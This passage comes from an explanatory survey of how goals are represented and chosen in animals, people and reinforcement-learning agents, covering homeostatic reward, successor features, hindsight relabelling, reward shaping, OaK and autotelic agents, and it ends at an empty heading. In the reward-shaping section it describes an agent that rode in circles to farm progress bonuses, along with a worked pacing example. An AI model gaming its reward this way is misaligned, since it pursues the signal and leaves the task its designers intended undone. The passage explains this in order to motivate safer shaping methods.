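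They also prove that an animal that maximises its discounted rewards minimises its discounted distance from the set point. This result depends on discounting. Suppose one animal reduces a deficit of 50 to 10 and then to 0, and another reduces it to 40 and then to 0. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first earns 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 49 and the second earns 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the animal that recovers faster earns more.

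The theory also covers animals that act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the incentive salience model can't explain this, because the body is still at its normal temperature when the cue appears.

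Explaining the salt experiment takes more than the reward formula, because a learner that stores a value for each combination of cue and bodily state has no value for a sodium shortage it has never experienced. A learner can respond correctly the first time if it instead predicts the taste, estimates the effect on its sodium level and then applies the formula. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that works this way. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) used a homeostatic model to reproduce both approach to sodium and avoidance of it in simulations, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same theory to dopamine signals. These models show that a fixed rule over needs can produce the reversal, though other rules could too.

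Even for eating, we can't identify the rule from behaviour alone. To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on need to the food's reward. If the drive is the square of the gap between the animal's level and its set point, a bonus of 400 for a portion that raises the level by 20 has the same effect as raising the set point from 100 to 110, or as the animal underestimating its level by 10. An observer who saw only the overeating could not tell whether the animal had an extra goal, a different set point or a false belief about its body.

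A fixed rule over needs therefore covers hunger, thirst, salt appetite and temperature, including sudden reversals. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory applies only to rewards that a bodily system regulates, which leaves out company and novelty. They also assume a fixed set point, and suggest that letting experience change it might help explain drug addiction. Animals sometimes give up bodily stability altogether, as when parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

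### Goals with no obvious need behind them

Children invent goals that serve no bodily need. Gershman describes experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) with four- and five-year-olds. In one, pencils were attached to a wall, some within easy reach and others high enough to require a jump. When an adult asked the children to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one. When the adult suggested playing a game to get the pencil, they tended to jump for a high one. In another experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Children told to get the stickers all walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral.

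Children's goals may be arbitrary, but once children have chosen a goal, they pursue it efficiently. Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Schulz call this conditional rationality in a 2024 paper. Adults also pursue arbitrary goals efficiently. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs.

A model that gives children a reward of 1 for a pencil, minus the effort of getting it, predicts that they will take the easy pencil in both conditions. A modeller could add "playing" to the state and reward jumping whenever it applies, but would then need another entry for the spiral and for every new game children invent. A more promising option is a fixed, higher-level rule that rewards children for choosing goals that teach them something. Gershman proposes a rule of this kind, in which agents choose goals likely to turn out better than they expect. It is still an open question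 whether one such rule can predict which goals people choose.

People also come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted for another reason. Herd, Read and colleagues explain this through association in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. Things and ideas that predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people learn to pursue money and perhaps stamps. Keramati and Gutkin's model includes part of this process, since a light that predicts food gains value through learning. But the light's value depends on the food, and further learning will lower it if food stops following the light.

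Herd and colleagues hypothesise that some acquired goals persist after the original reason for them is gone. In their example, a Christian helps the poor in order to follow God's word and reach the afterlife, then loses their faith but keeps helping. If this person keeps finding new ways to help, habit alone doesn't explain their behaviour, and helping seems to have changed from a subgoal into a final goal.

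A defender of fixed needs could reply that helping had always brought approval too, which kept the believer helping. Testing this would require someone to lose both the faith and the approval. Herd and colleagues offer the believer as an illustration and report no experiment that separates the two explanations.

### Goals that change how a situation looks

In a Markov decision process, the designer lists the possible states and then assigns rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that a person's goal instead determines what the states are. Someone crossing a busy road notices the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road notices which cars are free.

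The main example is a walk to a park by one of six routes. If the walker only wants to reach the park, all six are equally good, and the walker can treat them as one option. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass a café and those that don't.

Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if they rank equally. A change of goal therefore changes which distributions share a state, as well as the values assigned to the states.

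A defender of fixed states could reply that a detailed enough state would record the route, the café and everything else that any goal might need. Amir and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but point out that the number of states would grow, for example when a rat must visit several places in a set order before it gets food. They predict that an agent would learn such tasks faster if it grouped experiences by its goal. The two sides therefore disagree about which description a limited mind could learn and use.

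Amir and colleagues also apply their proposal to how people choose goals. If a person's values come from their current goal, using those values to choose the goal is circular, and adding higher-level preferences only raises the question of where those come from. They suggest judging a goal partly by whether the agent could reach all the telic states the goal creates. Early in a chess game, for example, developing the pieces is a more useful goal than checkmate because a player can see how to achieve it.

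An agent that chose its goal only for reachability would choose to be indifferent to everything, because an agent that ranks everything equally has only one telic state and is always in it. Amir and colleagues therefore treat the choice of goal as a trade-off between how reachable it is and how finely it divides up experience. Deciding how much weight to give each is itself a value judgement.

### Choosing to have different values

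Some choices change what a person will value afterwards. Gershman gives the example of deciding to have a baby, which may radically change what a person finds rewarding, and contrasts it with foraging, where an animal finds the same things rewarding wherever it chooses to go.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Paul argues that having a first child can be both. Under ordinary decision theory, would-be parents must assign a value to each outcome, but they can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and having a child may change the preferences they would use to judge it. Paul concludes that they can't choose rationally by imagining what each life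 would be like, but they can by considering whether they want to discover who they would become.

The main reply, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed in detail, is that people can treat their future values as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose a couple learns from other parents that having a child gives people like them a 60% chance of a life worth 10 and a 40% chance of one worth −5. The expected value is 4, so they should have a child if staying childless is worth 2. Paul objects that if they let statistics about other people settle such a personal choice, they stop deciding from their own point of view.

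The calculation also needs a common scale for the values people have before and after the change. Adding "is a parent" to the state does not provide one, just as state augmentation did not settle which of Bob's two rankings to serve. Pettigrew's later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes weighting the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often acquire values gradually and on purpose, rather than in a single moment of choice. A student may take a music class because she wants to love classical music, although it still bores her. She can't yet act on the full value of music because she doesn't grasp it. Callard says she acts instead on a "proleptic" reason, one based on a partial grasp of a value she expects to understand better later. Aspiration differs from ambition, in which people already know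 what is good about the thing they want.

Critics can reply that the student needs only ordinary reasons to begin. She may be curious, trust friends who love music, or want to spend evenings with them. On this view, enjoying music starts as a subgoal of things she already values and later becomes a final goal, much as helping the poor did for the believer. One fixed set of values could then explain why she began.

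Callard answers that such reasons leave out how the student judges herself. If she only wanted company, she would have no reason to be dissatisfied when she got it and the music still bored her, whereas an aspiring music lover would think she was still missing something. Both sides can agree that once she loves music, she may keep going to concerts after her friends lose interest. They disagree about whether she was already acting for the sake of music when she signed up for the class.

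## Agents that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent can take up a new goal in a single step, but its designers have to train it on many goals in advance. Training on each one separately would take far too long, so much of the research is about using experience with one goal to learn others.

### One value function for many goals

Suppose a robot has learned how good each room is as a starting point for reaching the study. These values are no use when someone sends the robot to the garden. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) addressed this problem with DG-learning, a method for goals that change while the agent learns. For each state, action and goal, the agent stores an estimate of how many steps it needs to reach the goal.

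With DG-learning, a single move can improve the estimated distances to every goal. Suppose a robot heading for the study moves from the hall to the kitchen, which it already estimates is three steps from the garden. It can record that the garden is four steps from the hall by this route, although nobody has asked it to go there. In Kaelbling's experiments, DG-learning outperformed Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't exploit this structure, in a moderately large simulated environment where actions had uncertain results.

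The table of estimates grows quickly, since a house with 1,000 positions has a million pairs of position and goal. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, part of a 1996 survey, describes a later algorithm by Kaelbling that divides the environment into regions, each with a landmark at its centre. The agent travels from landmark to landmark until it is near the goal, so it needs detailed distances only for nearby places.

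In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that estimates V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. In one design, one part of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers and another does the same for the goal. The network then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get the value. It can therefore estimate the value of a state for a goal it was never paired with in training.

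Schaul and colleagues trained one such network on half of the possible goals in a small grid world with deadly lava, and it produced useful behaviour for the other half. In a harder test, they trained a network only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could also reach goals in the fourth. This worked because the network described states and goals with the same features, and its training had included starting points in the fourth room. In both tests, Schaul and colleagues supplied the correct values for the training goals, so the results concern generalisation, not how an agent would learn those values by trial and error.

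### Turning a miss into a hit

Learning can be hard for an agent that earns a reward only for reaching its goal, because an untrained agent may never reach it. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The player can learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

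Suppose someone sends the robot to the study, and it ends up on the balcony. The robot receives a reward of 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for any other step.

| Step | Reward if the goal is the study | Reward if the goal is the balcony |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen to hall | −1 | −1 |
| hall to bedroom | −1 | −1 |
| bedroom to balcony | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step looks equally bad. Hindsight experience replay stores a second copy of the steps with "balcony" in place of "study" and recalculates the rewards, so the last step now counts as a success. The algorithm then trains on both versions. The second version is valid evidence because the goal influences which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions lead to. The method requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from a different policy's behaviour.

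Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle with a row of n switches, in which the agent flips one switch at a time to match a random target. A standard deep learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to n = 13 (8,192 possible settings) without relabelling, but up to n = 50 (over a quadrillion) with it. They also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift objects to a target position. Relabelling was crucial to this training, and the resulting policies worked on a physical arm without further training.

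McGill University's *Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy that reached one goal by accident while aiming for another may not get there when asked to. Relabelling also depends on where the agent happens to go. If the robot never climbs the stairs, none of its records can be relabelled as a successful trip to the attic.

### Scoring old behaviour with new weights

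Some changes of goal alter only how much each possible outcome matters. When an animal becomes thirsty, for example, water gains value relative to food. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) represents such a goal as a list of weights w. Each step has a list of features φ, such as the numbers of teas and coffees served. The reward is r = φ · w, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

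Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. Writing φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features at successive steps,

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …]
= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w
= ψ(s, a) · w.

The weights can move outside the sum because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, ψ(s, a), is the expected discounted total of each feature. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. Successor features depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so an agent that has learned them can evaluate the same policy for any new weights by multiplying the two.

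Suppose the robot is serving drinks at a party. From the kitchen, it can go to the garden, to the terrace or upstairs, where it then chooses between three rooms. During training it tried every room, and it learned one policy that maximises teas and another that maximises coffees. The table ignores discounting.

| Trip | Teas, coffees | Score when w = (0.9, 0.1) | Score when w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
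| garden | 10, 0 | 9 | 5 |
| terrace | 0, 10 | 1 | 5 |
| upstairs, tea drinkers' room | 8, 0 | 7.2 | 4 |
| upstairs, coffee drinkers' room | 0, 8 | 0.8 | 4 |
| upstairs, mixed room | 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |

When tea has a weight of 0.9, re-scoring the old policies sends the robot to the garden, which is the best trip. When the weights are equal, the best trip is to the mixed room, but the robot won't find it. To score "go upstairs", it assumes it will follow one of its old policies once it gets there. The tea policy would pick the tea drinkers and the coffee policy the coffee drinkers, so going upstairs scores only 4, and the robot goes to the garden or the terrace instead, either of which scores 5. If someone carried it upstairs, it would choose the mixed room, which would then be one action away.

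The robot is using a rule called generalised policy improvement, which picks the action with the highest score under any of the old policies. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the result is at least as good as every old policy. They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × d,

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list at any step and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones the agent has trained on. In the party example, d is about 0.14 for the first set of weights and 0.71 for the second, so the guarantee is five times weaker for the second. Even for similar goals it can be loose, since the multiplier 2/(1 − γ) is already 20 when γ is 0.9.

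Barreto and colleagues had agents collect objects in four simulated rooms and changed the value of each type of object every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The agents with successor features kept learning during each task, so re-scoring accounts for only part of this gain.

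Choosing the old policies more carefully can guarantee the best policy for every set of weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) gives an algorithm that selects which weights to train on until the policies form a convex coverage set, meaning that for any weights, at least one of the policies is optimal. At the party, three policies are enough. If the two weights add up to 1, the garden is best when tea's weight is above 0.7, the terrace when it is below 0.3, and the mixed room in between.

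Zero-shot reinforcement learning means acting well on a new reward function without further learning. A convex coverage set makes this possible for every goal that is a weighted sum of the features, but it can require many policies. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre and Barreto (2025) significantly reduced the number by training an additional policy that decides, as the situation changes, how to combine a smaller set. They proved that this still gives optimal behaviour for every weighted sum and can also solve certain goals that no weighted sum expresses.

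### What different inputs can express

The choice of goal input determines which requests a user can make and which new requests the agent is likely to handle.

| Goal input | Example | Hard to express | Likely to carry over to |
|---|---|---|---|
| target state | a cup on the study desk | how the cup gets there | similar targets |
| weights | tea 0.9, coffee 0.1 | anything missing from the features | other weightings of the same features |
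| temporal logic | serve tea, then coffee, and never enter the nursery | degrees of success | new combinations of familiar conditions |
| program | one point per cup, double after three in a row | wishes nobody can state precisely | programs that reuse familiar parts |
| text | something warm but not too strong | an exact score | requests that use familiar words and ideas |

Abel and Ho classify reward programs, like temporal logic, as more expressive than Markov rewards. They also describe work that lets an agent combine goals with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that can pursue "run the marathon" and "get injured" separately could pursue the first without the second. But a more expressive language doesn't by itself make an agent more capable, since it lets users ask for many things unlike anything in training.

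In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, to see what people's goals look like when nobody restricts their form. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that specifies what the player has to do and computes a score from a record of the player's actions. One game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A target state could not express this goal, because the block would end up in the same place if the player walked over and put it there.

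The games reused many of the same parts. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues then built a generator that changes and recombines programs, guided by a score for how closely a program resembles the human games. The score was learned by comparing those games with corrupted copies.

A further 100 people rated human and generated games on seven qualities, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed, without knowing which were which. They gave 892 sets of ratings. Generated games of a type that people had also invented showed no significant difference from human games on any of the seven qualities. Raters found generated games of new types harder to understand and less fun to play than the human games, and less human-like than either of the other groups. The programs could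 therefore represent a wide range of goals, but the generator was less successful at producing games unlike its examples. The ratings measure how good the games were as goals, not whether a learning agent could play them.

### Goals that arrive late

Sometimes nobody knows the goal while the agent is exploring. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of engineers who want one robot arm to perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each, and researchers who reanalyse drug trial data for outcomes they hadn't specified beforehand. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) notes that designers also tend to rewrite their reward functions when the first version produces the wrong behaviour.

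*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the problem into two phases. The agent first explores without rewards and records what happens. Someone then supplies a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and the agent must compute a nearly optimal policy from its records. A household robot, for example, would have to try every action enough times in each part of the house it has a reasonable chance of reaching, because its owner may later want something from any of them.

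*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) reports that the best algorithms of this kind need a number of exploration episodes that grows roughly as H³S²A/ε², where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the loss the designer will accept. This bound covers all possible reward functions at once, including any chosen after looking at the agent's records. If the reward function doesn't depend on the records, the bound falls by a factor of S, even if the agent doesn't see the function until it has finished exploring.

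### Goals that keep changing

When goals change between episodes, theorists measure an agent's performance by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark. Regret depends heavily on which benchmark is used. In a common setting called an online Markov decision process, the agent must choose its policy before it sees each episode's reward function, and the usual benchmark is the single policy that would have earned the most total reward across all episodes.

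Suppose a household wants tea and coffee on alternate days for ten days, and the robot serves tea every day. The robot is right on five days. No fixed choice of drink would do better, so its regret is zero. If the robot hears each day's wish in the morning, it makes more sense to compare it with a robot that serves the right drink every day, which gives a regret of five drinks.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference*, from October 2026, uses this stricter benchmark. Its agents see each goal before the episode starts but have to learn what their actions lead to. If an adversary fixes all the goals in advance, regret over K episodes grows roughly as √(SK), the same as for a single fixed goal. If the adversary chooses each goal in response to what the agent has done, the best possible agent's regret can grow as S^(3/4)√K. The regret of agents that ignore past goals ("goal-memoryless" agents)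 can grow as S√K.

With 160,000 states, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these rates give the best agent 20 times the regret of a fixed goal and a goal-memoryless agent 400 times. The comparison applies only to the hardest environments, and only when the number of episodes is at least the cube of the number of states. It also assumes that the best agent knows the adversary's strategy. The penalty could be much smaller in ordinary use.

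Remembering past goals helps because an adversary who knows the environment will choose goals that exploit the agent's mistakes. If guests keep requesting deliveries through a door that the robot expects to be open, their requests are evidence that the door often sticks. A goal-memoryless robot remembers every door it has tried but not the past requests, so it can't use this evidence. A household is closer to an adaptive adversary if it asks for whatever the robot did badly yesterday, and closer to one that fixes its goals in advance if it changes its mind for reasons unrelated to the robot's performance.

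Some exploration methods do even worse when goals are adaptive. Bayes-UCBVI, for example, estimates its uncertainty separately for each goal. These estimates are reliable for a goal fixed beforehand, but not for one that someone picks after seeing the agent's data. The agent can stop trying the best action, and its regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. This can also happen without an adversary if the agent sets its own goals from its data.

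### Goals the agent can't supply or foresee

An agent that takes goals as inputs can still receive a goal outside the range it trained on. If the robot's features count only teas and coffees, no choice of weights will make it value hot chocolate. Barreto and colleagues point out that their formula can represent any reward function exactly if a designer includes that function among the features, but the designer then has to know about it in advance. Relabelling requires someone to specify which goal each state achieves. This is easy when the goal is to move a box to a certain position, and much harder when the goal is for guests to enjoy themselves.

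The agent also evaluates each goal as if it will last. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the same goal throughout each training episode, and the derivation of successor features assumes that the weights stay the same at every future step. In the two-day purchase, the agent would therefore buy the tea pack, like the robot whose owner replaces its reward on the second morning. To prepare for a switch, it would need to predict its future goals as well as accept them as input.

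A person, a schedule or another part of the agent has to supply the goal. Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from". Relabelling determines which goals the agent learns about from past behaviour, not which it pursues next. A universal value function also helps little with choosing the next goal. If V(hall, study) is −3 and V(hall, garden) is −7, the robot can tell that the study is closer, but not whether going there is more worthwhile.

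## Agents that set their own goals

Some agents that set their own goals invent subgoals and judge them all by one main reward. Others have no main reward, so they need another way to choose among goals.

### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

To speed up learning on long tasks, designers often add small rewards for progress, a method called reward shaping. Each small reward works like a subgoal, and if it is badly chosen, the agent can end up pursuing it instead of the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a destination. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward over and over.

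Suppose the drinks robot has to carry a cup from the kitchen through the hall to the study. Delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step that brings the robot closer to the study. Delivering the cup is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, but pacing between the kitchen and the hall forever is worth 2.63, because the robot collects the bonus each time it enters the hall.

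Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and for a step from s to s' pays

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Let the potential be 0.5 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen and the study.

| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen to hall | +0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.45 |
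| hall to kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| hall to study | +0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

With the potential-based bonus, delivery is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9 and endless pacing is worth 0, the same values as without the bonus. The bonus still guides the robot, because its first step into the hall earns 0.45 before it has ever found the study.

The method works because the potentials cancel. Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

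(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy and so can't change their ranking. If the task ends, designers usually set the potential of every final state to 0, since otherwise the robot could get extra reward by finishing in one place instead of another.

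Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any bonus without this form, there is some environment and main reward for which every policy that is best with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular house, but the designer has to check that it is.

A potential is closer to an initial guess than to an extra goal. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for agents that store their values in a table and choose actions in common ways, adding the potential-based bonus has the same effect on behaviour as starting the value estimates at Φ. If the designer wrongly thinks the hall is promising, later experience can correct the guess.

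Designers can even revise the potential during training without changing the best policy. Each step must subtract the old potential of the state the agent leaves and add the new potential of the state it enters. The next step then subtracts the same number that was just added, so the two cancel. The agent's goal therefore stays the same even though its reward signal changes over time. The cancellation fails if stored experience mixes an old potential with one from a later stage of training.

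Extending the method can easily break the guarantee. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts. Behboudian's group instead shrinks the bonus gradually, so that none of it remains by the end of training.

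### Subgoals in the OaK architecture

In reward shaping, a person usually decides which steps deserve a bonus. Richard Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", leaves this kind of decision to the agent. It grew out of a University of Alberta research programme that Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. At each time step, the agent receives a single number, the reward, which "defines the ultimate goal of the agent". The agent has to create all its other goals itself, in five steps that Sutton lists in *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS).

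1. The agent constructs a new feature of the situation from features it already has. The robot might combine "holding a tray" with "every cup is full".
2. It poses a subtask, which is to bring about a situation where the feature is high.
3. It learns an option, meaning a policy for the subtask together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way.
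5. It plans with the model, so it can treat "get a full tray" as one move instead of hundreds of small ones.

The agent also tracks how useful each element is. If a model never helps it plan, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a different feature.

Many earlier systems trained options on subtasks that ignored the main reward, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose subtasks that keep it. While the option runs, the agent collects its ordinary rewards. When the option stops in state s, the agent receives the state's estimated value plus a stopping bonus,

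(w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) × xᵢ(s),

where xᵢ(s) is the level of feature i, wᵢ is the weight that the feature currently has in the agent's value estimates, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights it has had. Suppose being at the charging dock adds 0.1 to the robot's estimated value in a quiet week and 1 during a party. In a quiet week, the stopping bonus for reaching the dock is 0.9, so the robot learns a good route to the dock before it needs one. A feature whose weight never varies would make a useless subtask, because the agent could learn its value once and would never have to plan for a change.

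Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 72 cells, with two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching a goal in the second room gave a reward of 1, and each step through a patch of the first room gave a reward of -1. The best route goes around the patch and is worth 0.84. An option trained to reach the hallway with a bonus weight of 1 also went around the patch, whereas a shortest-path option went straight through it. Compared with using single actions alone, planning was much faster with the first option and slower with the shortest-path option.

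The agent's path depends on the size of the bonus. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduces the bonus by about 1%. With a bonus weight of 1, that is a loss of 0.01, which is trivial next to the penalty of 1 for a step through the patch. With a weight of 100, an extra step loses about as much as a step through the patch, and the agent in the experiment did take the shortest path.

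The stopping bonus therefore changes the best behaviour within the subtask, which a potential-based bonus would not do. The planning step protects the main goal because the agent scores every option there by the ordinary reward it is likely to bring. A poor option wastes planning time, but the bonus does not raise its score. In the two-room grid, planning eventually found the best policy with either option.

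In a larger grid with four rooms, where a third of moves went in an unintended direction, Sutton and colleagues again found that planning was fastest with reward-respecting options. However, they chose the hallways as features themselves and ran the later steps one after another, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent could find useful features on its own or carry out all five steps at once.

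OaK is supposed to do both continually. The Alberta Plan calls for "temporal uniformity", which means the agent runs the same algorithms at every step of its life, including any it uses to learn, plan or create subtasks. There is no separate training phase and no period when rewards count for more. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski acknowledge that departing from this rule may sometimes be better.

A temporally uniform agent can still have a goal that changes over time. The Alberta Plan expects environments to change, and it doesn't require the same situation to earn the same reward forever. If the household gives up caffeine, coffee no longer earns the robot any reward, and it learns to serve something else. But the plan gives the agent no way to question the reward, because the agent only learns how to get more of it.

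Sutton thinks play works this way too. In a May 2026 lecture, he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the baby as setting problems for itself (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). He also said he could not yet show large-scale examples of OaK, mainly because neural networks still can't learn continually without forgetting or losing their ability to learn. In July, he left the company Keen to start Oak Lab (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026).

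### LeCun's hard-wired costs

In the Alberta Plan, the reward comes from outside the agent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the fixed standard inside the agent. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Its intrinsic cost module measures present discomfort, such as a low battery, and designers can also build in drives like curiosity. The module is hard-wired, so neither learning nor the agent's own decisions can alter it. LeCun wanted this to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

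A second module, the trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic costs. It learns by looking up past situations in memory and comparing its predictions with the costs that followed. To act, the agent imagines a sequence of actions, uses a model of the world to predict the results, adds up the costs, and adjusts the sequence to lower the total. It then takes the first action or two and plans again.

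A third module, the configurator, prepares the others for the task at hand and sets subgoals. It also adjusts how much each cost counts, so that the total for a state s is

u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + … + v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + …,

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms are the critic's predictions, and the configurator chooses the weights u and v.

Although the intrinsic costs are hard-wired, the configurator can change their influence through these weights. Suppose a robot serving at a party has a low battery. Continuing to serve would have a battery cost of 4, and leaving to recharge would have a cost of 3 from the guests' displeasure. With both weights at 1, the robot recharges. If the configurator halves the weight on the battery, the cost of serving falls to 2 and the robot stays. At a weight of zero, the battery would have no influence, even though the hard-wired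 module would still measure it accurately. How well the intrinsic costs constrain the agent therefore depends on how the configurator learns, and LeCun left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

Since 2022, researchers have made the most progress on the world model. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained one on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm used the model to pick up and move objects by searching for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. The researchers supplied this picture and, for longer tasks, pictures of the intermediate steps. The system had no hard-wired drives, critic or configurator, so it did not test LeCun's ideas about where goals come from.

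### Choosing goals by learning progress

Autotelic agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", generate the goals they train on. In each cycle, an agent generates possible goals, selects one, pursues it with a goal-conditioned policy, judges whether it succeeded, and learns from the result. It may then relabel a failure as a success at a different goal, as in hindsight experience replay.

Choosing the goal is the difficult part. An agent that always picks the goal with the highest success rate will repeat what it can already do, and one that always picks the goal with the lowest will spend its time on impossible goals. A common compromise is to choose goals by learning progress, the change in performance over recent attempts. For example, a robot could compare its success rate over the last 20 attempts at each goal with its rate over the 20 before.

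| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry one cup to the study | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| carry a full tray upstairs | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| guess a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The robot practises with the tray. A robot that sought out tasks it fails at would be equally interested in the coin, and would prefer the coin as soon as it got better with the tray. Many systems use the absolute change in performance, so the agent also returns to skills it has started to forget. Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds also preferred tasks they were getting better at.

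Learning progress takes many attempts to measure reliably. With 20 attempts in each batch, luck alone typically shifts the measured success rate for the coin by about 16 points, so the tray's 20 points could easily be noise. More attempts would reduce the noise, but an agent with thousands of possible goals can't make many attempts at each.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one language model both invent small programming puzzles and try to solve them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. The model received no reward for inventing puzzles that it always or never solved. For other puzzles, the reward was one minus its success rate, so a puzzle it solved in one of eight attempts earned 0.875 and one it solved in seven of eight earned 0.125. The researchers supplied no training questions. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved their average scores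 on coding and mathematics tests by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively.

Most of this gain did not depend on learning which puzzles to set. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles, it scored less than two points lower than when they trained it to set them as well. The reward for setting puzzles measured difficulty rather than progress, since a puzzle the model solved one time in eight would keep earning 0.875 even if the model never got better at it. The researchers avoided the coin-toss problem by accepting only programs that always give the same output for the same input. The model could choose its puzzles, but it could not change the types of puzzle, the checker or the reward for inventing puzzles.

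### Pursuing positive surprise

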